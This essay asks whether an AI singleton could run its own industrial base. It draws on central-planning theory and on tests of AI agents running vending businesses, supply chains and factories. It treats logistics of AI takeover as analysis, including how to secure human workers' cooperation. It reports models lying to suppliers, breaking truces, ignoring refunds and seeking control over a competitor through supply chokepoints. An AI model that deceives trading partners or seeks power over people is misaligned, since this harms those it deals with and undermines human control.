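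Workers also have to eat, and a factory needs power, roads and a currency that its suppliers accept. The publisher of *Does Conquest Pay?* describes conquerors as "wielding a gun in one hand and offering food with the other". An AI might neglect its workers' food supply because it doesn't eat. If it took farmland for solar panels, or diverted so much electricity to its chips that the trains stopped, it could cut off its own supply of parts without intending to harm the people who made them.

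Workers could lose their reasons to work even if they were well fed. American firms expected profits and victory, and many French officials thought collaboration was the lesser evil. People who believed the AI would kill them once it had enough robots would have a strong reason to delay building those robots. Higher wages wouldn't help much, since the workers would not expect to live to spend them. The AI would need to make a believable promise about what would happen to them afterwards, which may be hard for a ruler that nobody can punish for breaking its word.

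Finally, the AI must be able to check what it receives. Even in a war effort that most Americans supported, the office that allocated aluminium for aircraft exaggerated its needs and for a time kept what amounted to two sets of books. An AI could count and test chips far more thoroughly than any wartime inspector. It would find it harder to tell whether a plant that threw away half its chips was having real trouble or working slowly on purpose, or whether someone had hidden a flaw that would appear only after two years of use. It could buy from rival plants and compare their chips, or it could put its own sensors on the production lines, which would mean closer supervision of a few plants but not of the whole economy.

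This would make the AI depend on many things that have nothing to do with chips. The technician who repairs a vacuum pump needs a doctor, a school for his children and a shop with food in it, and the AI would lose him if those services failed. But it wouldn't have to run the school or stock the shop, any more than the Navy did in 1943. If one part of the economy failed, the AI could often fix just that part, for example by shipping grain to a region with a failed harvest or guaranteeing the wages at one factory. It would have to manage the economy in detail only if food, transport and money failed together, because no working firms would then be left to buy from.

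## Economic theory on whether one planner can run production

An AI that lost or gave up its suppliers would have to decide what every mine and factory in its industrial base made. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a single planner can do this well. They had socialist governments in mind, so much of the debate is about consumers, which an AI planning only for its own machines would not have. It would still have to choose between different ways of making things, the problem that started the debate.

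### The calculation debate

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate by imagining a state that owned all the means of production and let people trade only consumer goods. People could still swap cigars for cigarettes, so cigars would have a price. But nobody would buy or sell a blast furnace, so planners would have no price for one and couldn't add up the costs of different production methods. Mises granted that an isolated farmer can choose between more grazing and more hunting without prices, because both processes are short. But he thought planners would need a common unit to choose between damming a river for electricity and extending a coal mine, because that choice involves many long processes.

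The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could find prices by trial and error. They would start with arbitrary prices, then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower that of anything in surplus until supply matched demand for every good.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the debate to what a planner can know. If a planner had all the relevant information, he wrote, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". But no planner ever has it, because it is scattered among many people. One person knows that a machine is idle, and another that a ship is about to sail half empty. Prices let these people coordinate their decisions without telling one another everything they know. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of firms use less of it, though hardly any of them know why.

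In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that if he were rewriting his earlier reply, he would put the equations on a computer and have the answer in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the electronic age, and a poor one because it goes through booms and slumps before reaching a solution. He conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer.

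Critics of central planning argue that the calculation is too large, that planners can't gather the facts it requires, and that some of those facts don't exist until people trade and compete. A faster computer helps with the first problem but not with missing or wrong facts. C4SS, an anarchist think tank, points out that people often confuse the first two objections.

### The size of the calculation

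Soviet planners drew up a balance for each product, comparing its expected output, stocks and imports with the economy's total need for it. If steel was short, they might raise the steel target, but the steelworks would then need more coal and electricity, so those balances had to change too. Said (2016), in *Optimizing things in the USSR*, calls the manual calculation "kind of a trainwreck".

Gosplan, the state planning committee, balanced only about 2,000 groups of products by the usual accounts, and left thousands more to other agencies and ministries. The economist Alec Nove put the number of distinct products in 1983 at 12 million, counting each type of ball bearing and each design of cloth separately, or about 6,000 products for every group that Gosplan balanced. According to the foreword to an edition of Mises's essay, the Soviet government also set 22 million prices, but setting a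 price is much easier than making sure the goods exist.

Nove's figure comes from Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, an essay that estimates how long a computer would take to find the best plan. Shalizi, a statistician, treats planning as linear programming, which means making a weighted sum as large as possible while staying within limits that are also weighted sums. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich devised this approach in 1939 for the plywood industry. For n variables and m limits, the best methods Shalizi knew of were guaranteed to finish in a number of steps proportional to

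(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε),

where ε is the error the planner will accept. If the number of limits grows along with the number of variables, the work grows as n^3.5. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long.

In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes, though Shalizi generously assumes one second. But a coat in Smolensk doesn't meet a need in Moscow, so a plan has to treat the same product in different places as separate variables. The table applies his scaling to the Soviet economy and to a hypothetical industrial base with 100,000 kinds of product.

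| What the plan covers | Variables | Time to find the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 products at 10 sites | 1 million | Under 0.001 seconds |
| 12 million products in one place | 12 million | 1 second |
| 100,000 products at 1,000 sites | 100 million | 28 minutes |
| 12 million products in 100 places | 1.2 billion | 116 days |
| 12 million products in 1,000 places | 12 billion | 1,000 years |

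The thousand years in the bottom row is Shalizi's own estimate. It is a serious obstacle to planning everything for everyone, but not to an AI planning only its own industrial base, unless that base is nearly as varied as a national economy.

Even the bottom row may be too pessimistic. Shalizi says that his formula is only an upper limit, and that economic plans might have a special structure that makes them easier to solve. He looks for a way to split an economy into independent parts but finds none, since everything needs labour. But it does help that each product uses only a tiny fraction of all the others. If each of the 12 billion products in the bottom row has 100 inputs, the full table of recipes has 1.2 trillion entries, far fewer than if every product used every other.

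An AI that used one fixed recipe for each product wouldn't have to search for the best plan. It could start with the chips it wanted and add up the inputs in rounds, each covering what was needed to make the inputs in the round before, as in Leontief's method. If each round were half as large as the one before, the inputs still missing after 20 rounds would be less than a millionth of the original order. Those rounds would take about 48 trillion additions and multiplications, or a twentieth of a second on a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, though moving the data would take longer. The plan would probably waste something, and it would fail if it called for more power or machines than the AI had. Newer linear-programming solvers, such as Google's PDLP, also make many passes through the table, each of which takes little computation. They have handled problems with billions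 of entries, though usually less accurately than older methods.

Fixed costs are a harder problem. Linear programming, like Leontief's equations, lets a factory be any size, but half a chip plant makes no chips, so the planner must decide whether to build each plant at all. Fifty possible plants can be combined in more than 10¹⁵ ways, and Shalizi points out that no general method finds the best combination quickly. But an AI that wanted only to keep its machines running could accept any combination that worked. Companies also decide whether to build plants without solving this problem, and Shalizi says that fixed costs also undermine the standard proofs that markets are efficient.

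### Prices without a market

Linear programming also produces the common unit that Mises said planners would lack. Suppose an AI's plant makes chips and motors. The AI values a batch of chips at 3 and a batch of motors at 2. Each batch of either takes one unit of power. A batch of chips takes two units of robot time and a batch of motors takes one. The plant has 100 units of power and 150 of robot time. If a is the number of batches of chips and b the number of batches of motors, the AI has to

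maximise 3a + 2b, subject to a + b ≤ 100 and 2a + b ≤ 150.

The best plan is to make 50 batches of chips and 50 of motors, which uses up both the robot time and the power and is worth 250. If the plant made only chips, it would run out of robot time after 75 batches, worth 225. If it made only motors, it would run out of power after 100 batches, worth 200.

With one more unit of power, the plant could make 49 batches of chips and 52 of motors, worth 251. With one more unit of robot time instead, the plant could make 51 batches of chips and 49 of motors, also worth 251. The shadow price of each input is therefore 1.

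The AI can now judge a new idea without solving the whole problem again. A pump worth 4 that takes two units of power and three of robot time uses inputs worth 5, so it isn't worth making. If a redesign cut this to one unit of power and two of robot time, the inputs would be worth 3 and the plant should make some. Hayek wrote that even a single mind that knew everything about a small, self-contained economy would have to give each scarce resource a numerical value and use those values to make small adjustments.

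Shadow prices hold only for changes within a certain range. With 150 units of power, the plant would make only motors, and more power would be worthless because the robots would have no time to use it. The prices also don't determine how much to make. A batch of chips uses inputs worth exactly 3 and a batch of motors uses inputs worth exactly 2, so a local controller with only the prices would have no reason to choose 50 of each. Using prices doesn't save any computing either, since Shalizi says that finding the best prices is as hard, as far as anyone knows, as finding the best plan.

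Still, the AI has compared costs without buying or selling anything. The economist Joseph Salerno denies that this is possible. In a postscript to the Mises Institute's edition of Mises's essay, he argues that planners who replaced consumers' values with "their own unitary scale of values" still couldn't know the opportunity cost of anything, meaning the value of what they gave up to make it. This version of the objection applies most directly to an AI planning for itself, but the example shows that it is wrong when the planner knows its aims and its recipes, because the AI can work out that using a unit of power for something else has an opportunity cost of 1.

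Mises has a stronger case when the planner has to guess about the future. In a later book, available on Econlib, he returned to the hydroelectric station and asked how a director could know whether it was the most economical source of energy. An AI would have to estimate the dam's lifespan and its own power needs forty years ahead, and it might be badly wrong. Private investors also have to guess, but there are many of them, they guess differently, and each one's losses are limited. A single planner's mistake could affect every plant it owns.

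The example also took the AI's aims as given, but choosing aims may be the hardest part of planning for a government. Shalizi asks how planners should decide how many towels a nappy is worth when citizens disagree and no one has a view on millions of products. An AI that plans only for its own machines can avoid most of this problem. It still has to decide how much it values computing now versus later, and how much risk of a breakdown it will accept. It can then value a bearing or a tonne of copper by how much each contributes to those aims.

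### Gathering the recipes

Some recent critics of AI planning focus on what people want. Robson and Tosi argue in *AI and Political Economy* that a planner would have to model the thoughts of every participant in the world economy in real time, because even the value of water depends on how people value everything else. This is a strong argument against planning by a government that wants to feed and clothe a country, but it largely doesn't apply to an AI whose plants supply only its own data centres.

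Such an AI would still have to know how things are made, and published recipes leave a lot out. Making a chip requires knowing, for example, that one particular machine drifts when the weather changes. Hayek thought such facts couldn't reach a central planner as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter. Soviet planners had trouble even with ordinary data. Said reports that one researcher complained of spending 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and only 10 per cent building models. Factory managers also lied about what they could produce, and Shalizi says mathematics has no good remedy for that.

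Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's objection in two ways. It can turn skills and local facts into data that a headquarters can store and copy, and it lets the headquarters deal with far more data at once. Their model has a headquarters and N local managers, each of whom decides how much effort to put into learning the job. Central ownership is better if

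λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Here λ is how many times as valuable a manager's effort becomes when the headquarters coordinates the plants, K is the number of plants the headquarters can keep track of, and α is the share of that effort's value the manager could realise without the headquarters. With 1,000 plants and an α of 0.2, λ must be about 12 to guarantee that central ownership is justified if the headquarters can keep track of only 100 plants, but only 1.2 if it can keep track of all 1,000.

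All of this assumes that the managers' knowledge can be transferred. If it can't, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find that the managers should own the plants, because owners have more reason to learn their trade well. That incentive matters for people, but a robot controller built to serve the AI's aims would presumably learn as well as it could without owning anything. Under their model, then, the AI has little reason to decentralise a base staffed by machines.

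Their evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart's headquarters decides what each store stocks. These cases show that central control can work when the job is simple and sales data record most of what matters. They are much weaker evidence that it can work in chip plants, where, in Lee's thought experiment, replacing a vanished workforce takes decades.

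Several writers replied in 2026 that more intelligence won't help central planning. DBx (2026), an economics blogger, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines, which told the Wall Street Journal that planning fails because productive knowledge is tacit, local, fleeting and private. DBx adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. In *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?*, Martinez discusses Cybersyn, a Chilean project of the early 1970s in which factories sent production data to a central control room, and argues that algorithms are only as good as the economic information they receive. Cybersyn is weak evidence for either side because a coup ended it in 1973.

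Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues in more detail that markets require people to interpret one another. It describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and years of living in the same town. It concedes that computers have learned to drive, once a standard example of tacit knowledge, but says that driving is mostly seeing and moving. By that distinction, running a chip plant is closer to driving, because an etching machine has no intentions to interpret and tests can show whether a finished chip works.

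Cosmos Institute also argues, more persuasively, that any dataset reflects someone's decision about what to record, so a system trained on it may never learn about whatever they left out. Data about machines can have the same gaps. If no sensor in a chip plant measures floor vibration, an AI with years of data may still be unable to explain why yield falls in the afternoon. It could install more sensors and run experiments, as engineers do now, but each experiment can take months.

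An AI could also reduce the information it needs by changing production as little as possible. Hayek wrote that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change", and that planning would be much less formidable if planners could make detailed long-term plans and stick to them. A business can't do this while competitors keep improving their products. A singleton could make the same chip for thirty years and come to know the production process extremely well. But machines would still break and ore would still vary. Hayek noted that even a highly mechanised plant depends on the surrounding market for unexpected needs such as roof tiles, and on one supplier stepping in when another fails. An AI without a market would have to keep spare stocks and idle machines to deal with such problems.

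### Knowledge that comes from competition

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* also argues that some knowledge doesn't exist until someone takes a risk. Sony launched the Walkman in 1979 although its surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People came to want one partly because it existed, so no planner could have found that demand in the data beforehand.

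An AI making its own spare parts has to discover better ways of making things, though it doesn't have to discover what consumers want, such as listening to music on the beach. Competition helps with both kinds of discovery. Rival firms try different methods at their own expense, and the ones that choose badly go out of business. An AI could imitate this by running several plants in different ways and comparing how much power, material and robot time each used per working chip. The plants wouldn't need to trade with one another.

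A single AI planner might lack variety of opinion. Sony's co-founder Morita went ahead with the Walkman though the rest of the company objected. If every plant's controller is a copy of the same AI, they may all overlook the same promising method, and no outsider will try it. This would slow improvement, which matters a lot for an AI that is trying to grow quickly and much less for one that already has designs that work.

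### Unlimited computing and human managers

In *Max*, Parson (2020) imagines an AI planner called Max that has unlimited computing power and runs the economy for people's benefit. People still choose what to buy, some still work, and firms still exist. Parson asks what Max should control.

He starts with a Max that sends every firm its inputs and sets its output, which is detailed economic management. The quantities match perfectly, but the firms' managers still have interests of their own. They can cut quality, steal materials or mistreat workers wherever Max can't see. More computing power doesn't solve this, because the managers know things that Max doesn't.

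Max could instead set every price and let firms keep some of their profits, which would give managers a reason to use materials well. But to set the right prices, Max would need the same facts that markets reveal, and Parson calls data the weakest link in the idea. Most of Max's prices would be close to market prices anyway. So Parson prefers a third version, in which buyers and sellers agree on a price and Max adds a tax or subsidy to correct for harms such as pollution. HumanProgress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* objects that plans like this overlook how property, prices and profit generate information. The objection has less force against the third version, which relies on markets to generate that information.

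Parson's reasoning counts against the dependence argument because even a planner that could calculate everything would do better to leave firms alone and adjust prices, as long as people ran the firms. This holds even if Max isn't kind, since managers would have at least as much reason to deceive an AI that wanted their output for itself. Parson notes that the problem changes if AIs manage the firms, though AIs separate from Max could also have their own interests. The problem would largely disappear if the managers were copies of the planner and shared its goals.

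### Why firms stop growing

Market economies already contain a lot of planning. Shalizi quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a visitor from Mars looking at Earth through a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines. The visitor would see mostly green, because most people work inside organisations where managers give orders.

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because buying things on the market has costs beyond the price, such as finding out prices, bargaining and writing contracts. A manager who gives orders avoids those costs. Coase also explained why firms don't all merge into one. As a firm takes on more activities, its managers make more mistakes and use resources less well. The firm stops growing when organising one more transaction internally costs as much as making it on the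 market.

Copies of one AI could run a much larger organisation than people can before buying from outside became cheaper. They wouldn't haggle with each other over pay, and one copy could share what it learned about a pump with the others within minutes. If their aims stayed the same, none would need to watch the others for cheating. But Coase's rule compares the cost of organising work internally with the cost of buying on the market, and AI would lower the second cost too by finding suppliers and writing contracts faster than people can. So even if copies made very large organisations workable, buying might still be cheaper for many things.

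Some difficulties of organising would remain even for identical minds. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that signals take time to travel and connections fail. A message takes several minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act on its own. On Earth the delay is a fraction of a second, which matters for catching a falling wafer but not for ordering next month's copper. They add that nobody can specify in advance everything that might go wrong, so local machines may need authority to act. An AI can give a copy that authority without creating a market, much as a company lets a plant manager stop the line.

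Coase's limit on firm size also depends on competition, because a firm that grows too large loses business to better-run rivals. A singleton has no rivals, so it could take over far more production than it could run well and survive the waste for a long time. It could detect the mistake only from its own accounts.

### An own base is a planned economy

An AI that built its own base to avoid managing the economy would therefore still be a planner. Within the base, it would decide what to make and how, product by product, with no outside prices to guide it except for the things it bought. Planning the base would differ from planning the economy in size. A base with 100,000 products at ten sites would require the kind of planning that large companies already do. A base as large as a big country's industry would be closer to what Gosplan attempted. The Controlled Materials Plan simplified planning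 by rationing three metals and leaving factories to sort out the rest, but the AI could do the same only if it had local controllers it trusted to make those decisions.

Planning also depends on whether the base uses robots or human workers. Robots need power and spare parts, which the plan already covers. Human workers want different things from one another, so the AI would again face the problem of consumers' wants. They may also hide what they know. The AI could deal with their differing wants by paying wages and letting them spend the money in an ordinary economy outside the base. Even Mises thought that a socialist state could let people trade consumer goods among themselves.

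Planning would be hardest in the industrial base's early years, when people still did much of the work and knew many production methods that the AI had not yet learned. Outside suppliers would also be most useful during those years.

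## Tests of AI systems that run businesses, supply chains and factories

Since 2025, researchers have put language models in charge of small businesses and short supply chains, but nobody has yet asked an AI system to plan an industrial base. Most of the businesses sell snacks, but they involve some of the same problems. To keep a vending machine profitable for a year, a model must order before stock runs out and cope with late deliveries. An AI supplying an industrial base would have to do the same with pumps and bearings.

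### One vending machine for a year

The American company Andon Labs tests AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes Andon Labs' first simulated vending business. In one run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't get its products into the machine. It searched the web for a support team that didn't exist, then announced by email that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging fees, the model sent an emergency complaint about unauthorised charges. In its best run, the same model managed the business well.

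According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Each model starts with $500, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |

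The first three figures come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, and the last comes from TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Opus 5 finished with about 40 per cent more than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. But newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, released between those two, was a step back.

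Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, and even Opus 5 earned less than a fifth of that. Andon Labs calculated the figure from about $206 a day for 302 days rather than from a human player's score. A singleton could tolerate that much inefficiency, but a run like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's would be a greater danger, because the model treated the business as over and left the machine empty.

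### Rivals and suppliers

In a competitive version of the test, several models run machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol came first in a July 2026 round, with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with $3,200.

Opus 5 often cheated. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. It refunded customers $8.54 over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. Opus 5 once reasoned that it could save money by ignoring refund requests, since it saw no clear penalty.

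Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer and so lock him into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Anthropic's Mythos actually did this to a competitor and could then dictate his prices. This is control through a chokepoint on a very small scale. The competitor still runs his own machine but can't stock it without the AI.

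These results suggest that current models can find ways to gain power over a trading partner but may be bad at keeping that partner, which matters for an AI that depends on other people's firms. A simulated supplier forgets everything when the year ends, but an AI that needed Zeiss for thirty years would suffer if Zeiss caught it lying. Dishonesty also isn't necessary for success. Sources reports that GPT-5.5 won one competitive round by charging less.

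### Real shops

In 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nicknamed Claudius, run a store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money*, Claudius chose the products, set the prices and answered customers, while people at Andon Labs handled the stock. In about a month it lost roughly a fifth of its starting $1,000. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* concluded that the company would not hire it.

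A second phase used newer models and better software, and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic says loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" was still wide. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained. In one case, Claudius was ready to sign a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, a type of contract that American law has banned since 1958.

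Other real businesses run by AI have done worse. At The Wall Street Journal, one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. According to Futurism, the kiosk went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* says that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running a café in Stockholm before a GPT model replaced it.

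Many of these losses happened because people persuaded the AI to do something foolish. This is a serious weakness if an AI manages human workers or buys from human suppliers, who would have stronger motives to manipulate it than office staff playing a joke. It matters much less if the AI has its own industrial base run by robots, because there are no customers to ask for discounts.

An AI can also run a business while leaving the physical work to people. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines for which agents made every business decision and paid people a fee to restock the shelves.

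### Twenty machines and a warehouse

In October 2026, *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test. A single agent runs 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, with customers modeled on sales records from real machines. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and chooses from 1,372 products. Deliveries to its warehouse take three days, and sending someone to a machine costs 35 yuan.

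Shi and colleagues compared five models against a fixed rule. The rule estimates demand from the past 30 days, sets a stock level that balances lost sales against storage and spoilage, and restocks each machine weekly.

| Manager | Average final assets (yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 |
| Fixed rule | 211,000 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 |
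| Kimi K3 | 92,000 |

Each model ran the business three times, and every run made a profit. Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule, and it did so in all three runs. Even GPT-6.1 Sol matched products to sites less well than the rule did. All the runs used the same simulated world, so the ranking might change in another.

The mistakes were mostly simple. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse and was not selling any. DeepSeek paid 35 yuan to add four items to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit. GLM tried to send out more units than it had, corrected the error, and repeated it five days later. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning, though Shi and colleagues caution that changing conditions may partly explain this.

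An AI running its own base could avoid most of these errors by letting a program like the fixed rule place routine orders and using language models only for cases the program couldn't handle. The cost of computing would hardly matter. Judging from the figures, GPT-6.1 Sol used about $240 of computing per run, less than 1 per cent of what it gained, and DeepSeek used about $3.

The test is still far easier than planning an industrial base, because none of the 1,372 products is an input to any other. When a vending machine runs out of crisps, the owner loses a few sales, but a shortage of bearings in an industrial base may also stop the machines that make bearings.

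### The beer game

The beer game tests decisions that affect one another. Business schools have used it since the 1960s to teach supply-chain management. Four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each week every player decides how much beer to order from the next one up. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. Players can't talk to each other, and beer typically takes two weeks to arrive. They try to minimise the whole chain's costs from holding stock and filling orders late.

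Suppose customers who used to buy four cases of beer a week start buying eight. The retailer's stock falls while it waits for deliveries, so it orders 12 to catch up. The wholesaler sees only the jump to 12 and orders 18 for the same reason, and the order that reaches the factory may be for 40. Then all the beer arrives, everyone has too much, and orders collapse. This growth of swings along the chain is called the bullwhip effect.

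In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to copies of the same language model. They tested each model in 30 identical 25-week games and compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students.

| Model | Average cost | Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Worst game |
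|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Without any help, GPT-5 mini ran up costs 33 per cent lower than the student teams did, and Qwen-3 4B's were 77 per cent lower. These percentages imply somewhat different averages for the students, so the comparison is approximate. With spending limits and shared information about demand, the models' costs were 50 to 80 per cent lower than the students'. Models of the previous generation had run up roughly twice the students' costs. None of the models in the table is among the strongest of 2026, and Qwen-3 4B is small enough to run on a laptop, so the results probably understate what AI can now do.

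The models were much less reliable than their averages suggest. Customer demand was identical in every game, but orders varied a little at the retailer and a great deal at the factory. They varied even when customers bought exactly four cases every week. Asking a model the same question 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't help, which Long and colleagues take as a sign that the models had no stable method for deciding what to order. A spending limit did help, cutting Qwen's average cost by 22 per cent and its worst result by 45 per cent.

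More information didn't always improve the models' decisions. Telling every agent the current customer demand lowered costs, but adding five weeks of history and analysis made the stronger models do worse than they did with current demand alone. Inventory data often made the swings larger, though people seem to respond differently. According to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), Croson and Donohue found in 2006 that sharing inventory data reduced the swings among human players but didn't eliminate them.

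The training results are the most relevant to the choice between an AI singleton running its own industrial base and relying on other people's firms. Long and colleagues got the large improvement in the table by training one model on the experience of all four roles. When they trained four separate models, each on its own role's costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They attribute the difference to information about the whole chain's costs. But in the version that produced their main results, the shared model was also scored on each role's own costs, so much of the benefit may have come from one model learning all four jobs.

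Copies of one AI running a single base could share experience in this way, whereas separate companies with their own AIs and trade secrets might not. This favours integration only modestly, because real companies can phone one another, sign long-term contracts and warn suppliers before a large order, all of which the game forbids. The factory in the game also never runs out of barley, however much beer is ordered. The game's supply chain has one product and four links, and neither this experiment nor the vending tests had an AI plan production from a mine to a chip.

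### Factories with few people

In all these tests, either people did the physical work or the simulation assumed it would get done. Some factories already need very few people on the production floor. Since 2001, the Japanese company FANUC has run a plant where robots build other robots, about 50 a day, and it says the plant can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. People still maintain the machines and decide what to build. The robots also contain parts made elsewhere, including precision reducers from specialist makers, so a highly automated plant can have low closure.

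Automation works best with rigid parts that are easy to grip. When Tesla tried to automate production of its Model 3, a robot meant to lay fibreglass mats on battery packs kept failing to pick them up. Elon Musk later said the company tested the car without the mats, could hear no difference and removed them. In 2018 he called Tesla's excessive automation a mistake. People also handle most changeovers, fitting new tools and adjusting a line until it makes a new product properly. An AI that kept the same designs for decades would need far fewer changeovers than a carmaker.

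Chip plants have automated even more of their routine work. Overhead vehicles carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software sets each box's route. Technicians still clean the machines' chambers, replace worn parts and run test wafers before production restarts. Engineers decide what to do when a measurement looks wrong. Chipmakers record how often machines need help but seldom publish the figures. If a plant had 1,000 machines and each needed a person once every 200 hours, technicians would get 120 calls a day.

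Humanoid robots might eventually answer those calls, but factories have mostly tried them on simpler jobs. In November 2025, the American company Figure published unusually detailed results from an 11-month trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours. They averaged one set of three parts every two and a half minutes, against a target of 84 seconds, though they may have spent some of that time waiting for the production line. Figure aimed for no human interventions during a shift but did not say how many there were.

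Slow robots can still be useful. UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, has said that its Walker S2 robot is 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person at tasks such as stacking boxes. At 40 per cent, a robot working 20 hours a day would do as much as a person working eight. But the productivity figures come from the company and cover repetitive work, whereas a robot repairing a vacuum pump has to deal with whatever it finds inside.

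Language models have done poorly at directing robots through less predictable tasks. In Andon Labs' Butter-Bench, they controlled a household robot on tasks such as passing the butter. Some models turned the robot in circles until they lost track of its position. People completed 95 per cent of the tasks and the best model 40 per cent, according to *Evaluating long horizon agent performance* (2026). At these rates, if a repair took five such tasks in a row with no second attempts, a person would finish it 77 per cent of the time and the model 1 per cent.

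A far more capable AI might control the same robot much better, just as Claude improved in about a year and a half from closing an imaginary business to earning more than $10,000. But the robot would still need spare parts. In the BMW trial, the forearm of Figure's robot failed more often than any other part, and an AI without people would need another robot to replace the forearm.
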